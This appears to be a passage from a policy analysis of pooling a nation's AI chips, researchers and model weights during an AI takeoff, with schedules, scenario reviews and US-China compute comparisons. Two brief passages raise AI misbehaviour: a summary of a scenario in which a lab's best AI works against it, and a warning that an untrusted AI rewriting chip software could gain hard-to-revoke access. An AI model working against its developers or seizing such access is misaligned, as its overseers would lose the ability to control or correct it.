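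That is a big condition, because the team tested quality only up to 9 billion parameters, and leading models are probably hundreds of times larger. Epoch AI calculates from earlier DiLoCo results that dividing a run among eight sites was like having 1.5 times less compute, so eight equal sites would do the work of about five. But the DeepMind team found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, which is encouraging for a national project.

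Some sites may not be worth including in a national pool. *GeoTrain* (2026) simulated three sites with unequal chips and links, and two planning programs both left out the weakest site at every delay tested. When the delay between sites reached 50 milliseconds, one program switched from joint training to a single site. A government that counted every chip in the country would overestimate the pool's capacity.

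### Separate jobs and the case against moving chips

Much of the work in a takeoff would not need fast links. AI researchers would run thousands of separate experiments, each of which could fit inside one data center, and copies of the AI researchers could run anywhere. Fast links are also unnecessary for much of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the best ones. For INTELLECT-2, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, more than 800 computers in different places generated the attempts, which took about four times as much compute as the training.

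A project could therefore get most of the benefit of pooling without a national training run. It would train its largest model at its own best-connected sites, and move experiments and AI researchers to the borrowed chips. This would be less useful if progress came to depend on very large experiments, since no experiment could use more chips than the largest group of well-connected sites has.

Relocation is hard to justify on grounds of speed. Suppose that distant sites lose a third of their compute to poor coordination, as in the eight-site case. Let *T* be the time left in the takeoff and *m* the time during which moved chips stand idle. Moving them produces more total work only if

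*T* − *m* > (2/3)*T*, or *m* < *T*/3.

If a year is left, the move would have to take less than four months to be worthwhile, about as long as the record-setting construction of Colossus took. If the project needs a new data center and the chips sit idle for the typical 24 months, the takeoff would have to last more than six years. Separate jobs lose almost nothing to distance, so moving the chips for them never makes up for the idle time, and the remaining reason to move them is security.

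### Software for different chips

American compute includes Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and software written for one kind needs adapting before it runs on another. Counts in H100-equivalents don't show this difference, and Epoch AI warns that they also don't account for how stable each chip's software is.

According to *MemX* (2026), chips from different generations of one company mostly differ in speed and memory, while chips from different companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, also differ in their basic instructions and in how they connect to each other. Each company supplies its own software for passing data between chips, and *HetCCL* (2026) explains that one company's version cannot work with another's. But the servers share a common type of network, so engineers can build a bridge between them.

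Different generations of chips already work together well. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a training run on two generations of Google's chips. The slowest group of chips trailed the fastest by 18%, and the researchers then made the speeds still more uneven. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With the paper's new method, they did useful work all the time, and the model was about as good.

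A training run can also combine chips from different companies. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds of up to 98% of an all-Nvidia system's. The models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a run thousands of times larger could still hit unexpected problems.

A hurried project would probably avoid the problem by giving each kind of chip its own jobs, but it would still need a version of its model for each kind. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, so it could use most of the country's compute with little new software. A lab that had always worked with one kind of chip might need months to adapt its code and find the errors. A government therefore has reason to consider how many kinds of chips each lab can use when it chooses the lead project, and to pay other labs to prepare versions of their models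 in advance.

### Copying model weights

Copying the weights is the quickest step. Suppose a model takes up 10 terabytes, enough for 5 trillion parameters at two bytes each. A link of 100 gigabits per second would carry one copy in about 13 minutes. Sending copies to ten sites one after another would take a little over two hours. A site that will continue training the model also needs a record of recent changes to each weight, which can make the files about seven times as large. At that size, one copy would take about an hour and a half.

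The government would need much longer to decide where copies of the model weights may go, because each new site gives spies another place to steal them from. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that many of the necessary security measures would take months or years. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated American AI labs, and they note that existing data centers contain Chinese-made parts that could hide surveillance devices. They want a new data center with security built in from the start.

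Their report draws on more than 100 interviews, but it argues for urgent government action, and its redactions make it hard for outsiders to check how bad security is. If they are right, the safest site would not be ready in time for a fast takeoff unless construction had begun long before. Pooling compute at existing sites would give the leading project more computing power but make its model easier to steal, and a thief with enough chips would gain much of what the project had achieved.

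Anthropic's agreement to run Claude on Colossus 1, in a competitor's building, shows that a company can accept this sort of risk within weeks. Officials might be more cautious with a model close to superintelligence. They could keep that model at a few well-protected sites and send only small experimental models to the others. The project then couldn't run its best AI researchers on most of the borrowed chips, but those researchers could still direct experiments there remotely.

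The project would probably gain more from rival labs' training methods, which are in the labs' code and known to their researchers, than from the weights of their models. Engineers cannot average two models with different designs into a better one, though the project might use a rival's model to check its own model's work.

### Clearing and merging the researchers

If the government makes the project secret, its researchers will need security clearances. A first top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024 and 2025. Officials can grant an interim clearance within weeks, but it usually doesn't give access to the most restricted programs. Normally, only US citizens can get a clearance. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American labs are Chinese nationals, so a strict rule would exclude many of the people the project most needs.

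Before any takeoff, a government could grant security clearances to several hundred citizens at the main labs. Another option is to leave most of the research unclassified and restrict only military uses and access to the strongest model's weights. This would let foreign researchers keep working and avoid the eight-month wait for clearances, but more people would know the project's methods.

Merging teams takes time even without clearances. Google announced in April 2023 that it would combine its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. The merged lab released its first large model, Gemini, in December, less than eight months later. The two labs already had the same parent company and used the same kind of chips, which must have helped. A merged team can therefore deliver a large model within eight months, but nobody knows whether either lab would have produced a similar one sooner alone.

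OpenAI and Anthropic would have a harder time combining their staff, who use different code, own shares in competing companies, and in some cases left one lab because they disagreed with how it was run. A project could avoid most of these difficulties by borrowing small groups for particular tasks, such as adapting the model to Google's chips, and leaving everyone else where they are.

Resignations could do more damage than slow cooperation. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which was ready to hire them all, and Altman was back in less than a week. If the government had already pooled the main American labs, unhappy researchers would have fewer places to go, but they could still retire, work abroad or do less. They would probably be more willing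 to stay if their own company led the project, or if they thought the emergency was real.

As AI takes over the research, each researcher's departure should matter less. But people may still supply much of the judgment at first, and they check whether the AI is doing what it should. Losing a third of the safety researchers could be a serious problem even if AI abilities kept improving without them.

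### How much AI could speed up the changeover

AI could help most with software. An automated coder could adapt a model to a new kind of chip, write tests and fix errors at all hours. If this work takes human engineers three months and AI does it four times as fast, the project would save a little over two months. Some errors appear only after days of running on thousands of chips, so the work would still take at least days.

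AI could also plan the order in which sites switch over, draft contracts, and sort security clearance applications. It could do much less to speed up digging a fiber route or interviewing an applicant's neighbors.

A government may want to pool compute because it does not fully trust the AI. If it then lets the same AI rewrite the software that runs most of the country's chips, the AI could gain access that would be hard to take away. Checking the AI's work would use up part of the time it saves.

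### How much work the changeover would interrupt

Chips are out of use while they are being switched to the national project. If the project took over more than 6 million H100-equivalents without moving them, and each was out of use for a week, the lost compute would equal about three and a half weeks' use of everything OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Engineers could switch one site at a time, so the leading project would never have to stop. Moving chips wastes far more compute per chip. If moving the 276,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 put them out of use for four months, the loss would be almost 80% as large, with less than 5% as many chips.

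The previous users would lose more than a week, since their work would stop for as long as the project kept the chips. The government could begin with chips awaiting installation, then take those doing work that can be delayed, and leave hospitals, banks and other essential users until last. The leading lab would also lose engineering time, because the engineers who know its software best would have to help with the new sites instead of improving the model.

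### A best-case and a cautious schedule

The times below are estimates that combine the evidence above with guesswork. They count from the day the project has the right to use the assets. In the best case, the owners cooperate, the government has approved the sites beforehand, and the leading lab's software already runs on every major kind of chip. In the cautious case, the project has done none of this in advance.

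| Step | Best case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve other companies' sites for the weights | 1 week | 3 months |
| Copy the weights to ten sites | Hours | 1 day |
| Run the first 200,000 or so borrowed chips | 1 month | 4 months |
| Adapt the software to other kinds of chips | Already done | 6 months |
| Run most of the pooled chips | 2 months | 9 months |
| Get useful work from rival labs' researchers | 1 month, in small groups on loan | 15 months, after clearances and a merger |
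| Finish one large training run at several sites | 5 months | 18 months or more |
| Move into a new secure data center | Not attempted | 24 months |

A government can use the first borrowed chips long before the rest arrive. In the earlier illustration, an unprepared government needed five months to recognize the takeoff, decide to act and obtain legal rights. If it started on the first day of a one-year takeoff, in the best case it would have its first large block of chips by month 6 and most of the pool running by month 7. In the cautious case, it would have the first block by month 9 but most of the pool only by month 14, after the takeoff had ended.

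Good engineering cannot make up for a very late decision. In the historical cases, the median time from first warning to decision was nine months. Obtaining legal rights would take two more months and switching over the first site another one, so the first chips would be available in month 12 even on the best-case schedule.

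## Scenarios in which governments centralize AI

Each stage of consolidation can look feasible on its own but not fit with the others. For example, a government might get its legal order in two weeks, then find that the leading lab has no engineers free to set up new sites. Analysts can look for such problems by writing out a possible future month by month, or by running a tabletop exercise, a structured game in which people play officials and executives as a crisis unfolds.

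### What a story can test

Anyone who writes a scenario has to put the events in order. If a president reassigns data centers in November, someone has to draft the plan earlier, and the companies need a reason to go along. Readers can then point to any step they don't believe.

A coherent story can still be very unlikely. If five steps each have an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 33% chance. Extra detail makes a story easier to picture but lowers its probability further. In The Plateau, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, AI models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, and by 2027 the frontier has moved to small, cheap models that run locally. Nobody would need to pool a country's chips in that world. The scenario is coherent, but METR's measurements at Anthropic show 2026 going in a different direction.

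### Eleven months in Washington

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes consolidation in fair detail. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in March 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence that December, so the takeoff lasts nine months. In the "slowdown" ending, the company discovers in October that its best AI is working against it, returns to a weaker, more transparent model, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028.

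OpenBrain shows its newest model to the government in February 2027. A staffer writes a memo with options up to full nationalization, but advisers from the tech industry talk the president out of major action. By August, AI is clearly dominating AI research, and the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, the president carries out a version of this plan in November, after negotiating with the other companies. The government effectively shuts down the five trailing companies' most advanced AI projects and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

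The table fits these events to the five stages of consolidation. The scenario dates events only by month, so the durations are approximate.

| Stage | What happens in the slowdown ending | Months |
|---|---|---:|
| Recognition | Officials see the new model in February 2027, and the White House accepts what is happening in August | 6 |
| Decision | The August contingency plan becomes a decision in November | 3 |
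| Legal order or negotiation | The other companies agree to a deal in November | Under 1 |
| Technical execution | OpenBrain has the extra compute by December | Under 1 |
| Joint work | The enlarged project has a better model by January 2028 | About 1 |
| Total | | About 11 |

The total is close to the 10 months that the unprepared government needed in the earlier illustration, but the time is divided very differently. Washington spends nine months on recognition and decision, the same as the median in the historical cases. Everything else takes only about two months, compared with seven for the unprepared government in the illustration and three and a half for the prepared one.

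This schedule would fail on the race ending's dates, because the joint work would produce its first result in January 2028, a month after superintelligence. It succeeds in the slowdown ending with about three months left. OpenBrain's decision to slow down therefore gives the government time to pool compute. That decision is also why the government wants to pool it, since the company has lost its lead over China by retraining a weaker model.

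### Why the last steps go so quickly

In the scenario, the rival companies cooperate, which saves the most time. Their leaders agree to support the takeover in return for concessions, including a place in the project. According to the AI Futures Project, the oversight committee ends up with five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials. A share in the control of superintelligence might well persuade a chief executive. It would do less to persuade shareholders, or cloud customers who lose their service, but the scenario includes no lawsuits.

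The companies' consent also matters more than the Defense Production Act. The Act no longer lets the government requisition property, so a forced sale of data centers would have a weak legal basis.

Washington has made some useful preparations by November, with a plan in place since August and a joint management committee with OpenBrain since October. In May, OpenBrain's existing Pentagon contract requires everyone who works on the company's models to have a security clearance within two months, and most employees get one in time. Real top-secret clearances recently took about eight months on average, so a government would have to speed up the process a lot to match this.

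The scenario leaves out the work of running OpenBrain's software on five competitors' chips. By then AI writes all the code, which could plausibly cut months of adaptation to weeks. Even so, the best-case engineering schedule needed two months to bring most of the pooled chips into use, and the scenario allows about one month. Because AI already does most of the research, OpenBrain can benefit from its rivals' chips even if the companies' researchers never learn to work together, which would not be true early in a takeoff.

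The group wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, it asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. The November consolidation is therefore part of a story that the group had already decided would end well. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, praises the scenario but calls only the race ending realistic. It says the other contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". A friendly merger of six rival companies' compute within weeks is plausibly one of them.

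From the start, the group also thought that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario. A nine-month takeoff would then last from under two months to almost four years. At the fast end, even Washington's final two-month sprint would take longer than the takeoff. One co-author suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

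### China's earlier start

In the scenario, China's leader commits to a national AI effort in mid-2026. Companies begin sharing information immediately, and a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company, already uses almost half of the country's AI compute. More than 80% of new chips go to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which holds 40% of China's AI compute by February 2027. By August, DeepCent uses almost all of the country's AI compute, and more than half is at Tianwan.

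China takes a little over a year to do this, longer than the United States does, but it starts about eight months before takeoff. In the notation of the earlier condition, *s* is about −8 for China and, if recognition starts with the February briefing, about −1 for the United States.

China also avoids the main cost of relocation, because it sends new chips to the site instead of unplugging old ones. The numbers can be checked. Suppose Tianwan starts empty, receives 80% of new chips, and holds 40% of the total eight months later. If *n* is the number of new chips divided by the original stock, then

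0.8*n* / (1 + *n*) = 0.4,

so *n* is 1, and China's compute has to double in eight months. That is a rate of about 2.8 times a year, near the top of the two- to threefold growth that Epoch AI expected for the whole world in 2026. It would be hard for a country under export controls, though not absurd. The power plant solves the electricity problem, but builders would still have to finish the data center as fast as the chips arrived.

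### How the timetable has held up

The AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events in August 2026 and judged that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The gap between American and Chinese models was close to the one in the scenario, and 12% still seemed a reasonable guess for China's share of world compute. But the group saw no sign that the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects or heavily prioritized getting compute. The forecasters said they were not China experts, but thought they would probably have heard by then if it had.

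The slower pace might explain the missing consolidation. The scenario placed the Chinese decision in mid-2026, about 14 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take almost 19 months, which moves the decision to about November 2026. As of August, the prediction was therefore late but not clearly wrong. However, this explanation assumes that political decisions slow down in step with AI, and leaders can ignore a technology however fast it advances.

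A slower takeoff would help the US government if consolidation kept to its original schedule. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the race ending's nine-month takeoff would last a year. An 11-month consolidation that began a month before the takeoff would then finish two months before the takeoff ended. At 90%, the takeoff would last 10 months, and both would end at the same time. The November 2026 forecasts make this extra time less certain because they predict faster progress than the August forecasts did.

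### Aschenbrenner's government project

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) contains the best-known prediction that the US government would intervene in AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thought that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that automated researchers might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expected officials to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a government program, and he expected "some form of government AGI project", which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028.

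These dates leave the government little time. If AGI arrives in 2027 and the explosion takes a year, a project that begins in 2028 might not get its chips until near the end.

So far, Aschenbrenner has been more accurate about AI than about politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found in May that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true or were on track. But the labs had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Another review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), grades three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. That error matters for pooling because a rival country can start from good public models without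 stealing weights.

The government has moved closer to the companies in other ways. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that senior officials discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman floated the idea of giving the government shares. Shares could give officials a vote and early information, but they would not give the leading project more chips. The creation of the Super Intelligence Force in October suggests that Washington is considering whether to centralize AI, about when Aschenbrenner expected it to. For his prediction to hold, Washington would have to centralize AI within the next one or two years.

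*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* may therefore share a bias, because people who follow AI closely expect governments to react once the technology reaches a certain level. So far, AI progress has been closer to the two forecasts' schedules than government action has. This is weak evidence, since there are only two forecasts and both have time left to run, but it is consistent with the long delays before decisions in the historical cases.

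### Acting before takeoff

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, governments act before takeoff to slow it down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a verified US-China slowdown, with several companies in several countries scaling up slowly. The goal is to develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The blogger hardlyworking1 summarizes the steps in *Executive summary*. Each country publicly declares its compute, and the whole world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that make leading companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

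Plan A is legal control without reallocation. Governments learn where the chips are and limit their use, but the chips keep working for their owners. Publishing the algorithms would also give every company much of what it could learn by merging with its rivals. An official who wanted to pool compute mainly for safety might find Plan A sufficient, but one who wanted the largest possible lead over China would not.

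The plan still requires two rival governments to complete the recognition and decision stages before takeoff makes the danger obvious. Those stages take nine months in *AI 2027*, and its president decides only after months of visible takeoff and a public scandal, so the scenario gives little reason to expect governments to act early enough.

Plan A also shows that today's chips might matter little in a slow takeoff. In a passage quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, about 400 times what it probably had running at the end of 2025. With that much growth, a government could build a dominant project by directing new chips to it, as China does in *AI 2027*, and leave the existing ones alone.

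A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the Plan A scenario never considers governments simply taking over the AI companies. The reader argued that politicians would have strong motives to do so, and that a government that took superintelligence seriously would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. The objection has some merit, because the governments in Plan A are alarmed enough to stop training worldwide. But a government that can inspect and cap every large data center already has much of the control it would want from ownership. If it pooled the chips in one national project, the other side could take this as preparation to break the deal.

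### Exercises with human players

Tabletop exercises involve people, who can refuse, bargain or misunderstand. The published exercise that comes closest to testing centralization is Two Moonshots, from the research organization RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs. Participants advised the US president after hearing that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that it considered AGI and asked for government support.

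Players had trouble judging whether the technical claims behind China's schedule and the company's request were true, and they wanted the government to have the capacity to find out. To help American companies, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving labs access to government data. New data centers typically take about two years to build, so much of that investment would have taken effect after China's 12-month deadline. The published takeaways do not mention moving rival companies' chips to one project.

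How aggressively players responded depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored actions that would require bypassing the government's usual processes. This suggests that fear of a fast takeoff could shorten the decision stage, but the exercise did not measure by how much.

Six runs are also too few to estimate how often something would happen. If no group had pooled compute in any of them, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. RAND has since run many more games, and Girven counts 52 runs across nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. But those runs cover a range of questions, and each session lasted only two hours.

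Intelligence Rising, an older game about the AI race, takes longer. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says it lasts four to five hours and typically has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games. Rival companies have their own players, so the game can show them resisting a merger, unlike a game in which everyone plays a presidential adviser.

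Nobody appears to have published an exercise that measures how fast players centralize AI. Ordinary games are poorly suited to measuring this because a player can invoke the Defense Production Act in one sentence and receive the chips on the next turn. A better exercise would include government lawyers, cloud engineers and managers from rival labs, and have each say how long their step would take and what would have to happen first.

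The organizers could then repeat the game with takeoffs of six months, one year and three years, and change nothing else. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a written scenario that takes a similar approach, keeping the timeline of *AI 2027* but changing a few other assumptions. Players who know the exercise is about pooling would still recognize the need for it sooner than real officials would, so the organizers would have to hide the subject or measure only the later stages.

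## Whether a slow takeoff lets a lagging country catch up by centralizing

In an exercise like that, a longer takeoff would give players on both sides more time to pool their chips. The argument that the lagging country would gain more has four steps:

1. The speed of AI research depends more on the compute one project can use than on the national total.
2. Several competing companies share the leading country's compute, so its top project has only part of it.
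3. The lagging country's government can give almost all of its compute to a single project.
4. Pooling might take a year or more, and a longer takeoff leaves more time to finish it and benefit from it.

The AI Futures Project accepts much of this in *Why America Wins*, a companion essay to *AI 2027*. The group writes that China could catch up with the United States, or even take the lead, if it did a better job of concentrating its compute, but the group still expected a modest American lead. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. If China gathered two thirds of its chips into a national project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute, and the top American company would probably have 15% to 20%.

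### Comparing the top projects

Let *A* be the leading country's total compute and *B* the lagging country's. Let *p* and *q* be their concentrations, the share of each total that the country's largest project can use. The lagging country's top project then has

*R* = (*q* × *B*) / (*p* × *A*)

times as much compute as the leading country's. At an *R* of 1, the two projects are equal.

This example uses round numbers close to those in *AI 2027*. The leading country has 70% of the world's compute and its top project has 20% of the world's compute, so *p* is two sevenths. The lagging country has 10%, and its top project uses a quarter of that.

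| Who pools | Leading country's top project, % of world compute | Lagging country's top project, % of world compute | *R* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 20 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| Only the lagging country | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Both, but the leading country only in part | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Both completely | 70 | 10 | 0.14 |

Pooling quadruples *R*, but the lagging country is still only halfway to parity. With *q* at 100%, *R* is above 1 only if

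*p* < *B*/*A*,

which here means that the leading country's top project must have less than one seventh of the national total. It has twice that.

If both countries pool all their compute, *R* equals *B*/*A*, however concentrated each country's compute was before. The lagging country therefore gains when both pool only if its compute was initially more divided than the leading country's. In this example its compute was slightly more divided, so *R* ends at 0.14 instead of 0.125.

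### How much of the takeoff is left after pooling

Suppose pooling takes 12 months and begins on the first day of the takeoff. A 9-month takeoff would end before the pool was ready. The pool would be available for the last half of a 24-month takeoff and the last two thirds of a 36-month one.

The total compute each project uses over the whole takeoff is a better measure of what pooling is worth. If only the lagging country pools its compute, its project uses 12.5% as much as the leading one in the 9-month takeoff, 31% in the 24-month takeoff, and 37.5% in the 36-month takeoff. If the leading country responds by spending the second year of the 36-month takeoff partially consolidating its own compute, the last figure falls to 25%. These totals slightly understate the pool's value, because a chip does more useful research late in a takeoff, when it runs better AI.

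Starting to centralize early can help a lagging country as much as a slow takeoff can. In *AI 2027*, China starts eight months before the takeoff. With that head start, a 12-month effort would finish in month 4 of the takeoff, and the country could use the pooled compute for more than half of even a 9-month takeoff.

### Chinese and American compute

Recent estimates of the American advantage range from about seven to one to nine to one. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and that China had about 10%, as 何 reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). Dan Wang gives a ratio of roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) gives the highest figure, nine. At these ratios, the break-even concentration is between 11% and 14%. If the top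 American project has a larger share of American compute than that, it has more compute than China would have even with perfect pooling.

China's total compute depends heavily on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which is meant to cover all chips, estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 0.46 million came from legal imports, 0.45 million from smuggling and 0.9 million from Chinese chipmakers. The remaining million or so are chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely.

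A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, also reached 2.8 million. This agreement doesn't add much confidence, because the second estimate depends on a guess about how many of China's chips are busy at any moment. ChinaTalk calculated that the work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divided by its guess of 20%. A guess of 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

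The table compares the compute China would have had at the end of 2025, if it had pooled all of it, with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the roughly 5 million that Google owned.

| What China pools | H100-equivalents | *R* against OpenAI | *R* against all of Google's chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only chips in Epoch AI's ownership count | About 1 million | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All chips inside China | 1.8 million | 1.0 | 0.4 |
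| Chips inside China and chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 1.6 | 0.6 |

On these figures, the lagging country's case was much stronger in 2025 than it is in *AI 2027*. OpenAI had only about 11% of the world's running compute, so China could have matched it by pooling every chip on Chinese soil. But that comparison overstates China's position, because OpenAI was using its chips, while some of China's were still in transit or awaiting installation. The chips China rented from foreign cloud providers would also be the hardest to keep, because Beijing cannot order those providers to serve a Chinese national project, and Washington could order the American ones to stop.

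The top American labs have since widened their lead. Forecasts of OpenAI's power capacity suggest that its compute will quadruple again in 2026. If it does, and the world's compute triples again, OpenAI will end the year with about 14.5% of the world's compute, or 20% of the American total. If China then had 10% of the world's compute and pooled all of it, its *R* would be about 0.7, or a little under 0.6 if Parrack's ratio is right.

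There is less evidence about how concentrated China's compute is now. The AI Futures Project thought that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, had barely 1% of the world's compute in 2025, or about a fifteenth of the group's estimate of China's total. Larger Chinese companies probably had more. If the top Chinese project has a quarter of the national total, *R* is now about 0.17, and complete pooling would quadruple it.

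### What the leading country can do with the same time

The argument that a lagging country can catch up by centralizing assumes that the leading country's compute stays divided throughout a takeoff of several years. This is the argument's weakest assumption, because the leading country's top project could grow a great deal without any government program.

Google could do it most quickly. According to Epoch AI, about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. If Google gave DeepMind all its chips, DeepMind would have about a third of American compute, well above the break-even point. Google would lose a lot of revenue and break contracts with cloud customers, but it would not need an act of Congress or a merger with a rival.

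Ordinary commercial growth might have a similar effect more slowly. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the top two labs start with 20% of world compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. By the same arithmetic, a company that started a three-year takeoff with 20% of American compute would finish with 47%. The *R* of a fully pooled China would then fall from about 0.7 to 0.3, even if China's total kept pace with America's.

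Growth like this cannot continue once the top labs have absorbed most of the available compute, because they can then grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI notes that investment in AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Competition could also divide the compute between two or three large labs, leaving the top project with less than half of the national total, though still a far larger share than OpenAI had in 2025.

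The leading country can also outbuild its rival. If its compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and the lagging country's grows by *h*, then *R* changes by a factor of (*h*/*g*)*ᵗ* over *t* years. Suppose American compute triples each year and China's only doubles, both invented rates. *R* then falls by a third every year. Pooling multiplies *R* by four, but only once, and growth at these rates would use up that gain in

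ln 4 / ln 1.5 ≈ 3.4 years.

China would benefit most from pooling in the first year or two after finishing it. By the end of a much slower takeoff, China would be further behind than at the start.

Rapid growth makes pooling easier for both countries. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the compute running at the end of any year was added during that year. If a country's compute grew that fast, a government that sent every new chip to one project, much as China does in *AI 2027*, could therefore concentrate about 70% of the country's compute there in a year. Growth may be slowing, since *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if total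 compute grew at that slower rate, 60% of it would be new after a year. The method would work less well in China if its compute grew more slowly, and the leading country could use it too.

### Export controls in a long takeoff

American export controls are the main reason to expect China's compute to grow more slowly. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that the controls raised the price they paid for the same compute by around 60%. If the controls didn't raise prices for American companies, those companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute, which is close to the ratio of the existing stocks.

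Chinese factories are unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI estimates, in a report listed on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress, as quoted by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of American production, which also includes chips from companies such as Google.

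The 1% figure for 2028 comes from multiplying two gaps. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable supply as Huawei in 2028. Nvidia's chips will also get about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output will be about 99 times as large. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

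The controls could also weaken. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment would also exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China had at the end of 2025. A single American licensing decision could therefore double *R*, which is half as much as China could gain by pooling all its chips.

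When the takeoff starts matters as well as how long it lasts. The AI Futures Project thinks China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict. China would then be in a strong position, especially as it can add electricity more easily than the United States can. A one-year takeoff that began in 2032 might suit China better than a three-year one that began in 2027. A five-year takeoff that began in 2027 would end in 2032, so China might catch up in the takeoff's last years mainly by building chip factories, and pooling would matter less.

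Anthropic makes a more confident case for controls in *2028* (2026). It argues that a lab with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use better AI to build its successors, so an advantage in chips becomes a lasting lead in AI. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its controls and stopped Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The mechanism is plausible, but Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from the policies it recommends.

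### Compute and research quality

Compute alone does not determine the quality of AI models, either between countries or among American companies. Wang puts the American lead at only six to nine months, even though the lagging country has a seventh of America's compute. Google has the most compute of any company, but Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that Google DeepMind looked behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding with AI agents. Anthropic, where METR later measured a doubling of the pace of progress, ranked only third in compute at the end of 2025.

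A lagging country can stay close because ideas spread. Researchers change jobs, labs publish papers, and rivals learn a good deal by using each other's models. The AI Futures Project credits these leaks and espionage for keeping all the big companies within about a year of one another. Leaks help a lagging project more than a leading one. A pooled Chinese project with an *R* of 0.7 might therefore stay within months of the leader throughout a slow takeoff, but it would have trouble overtaking the leader because it would have nothing to copy once it caught up.

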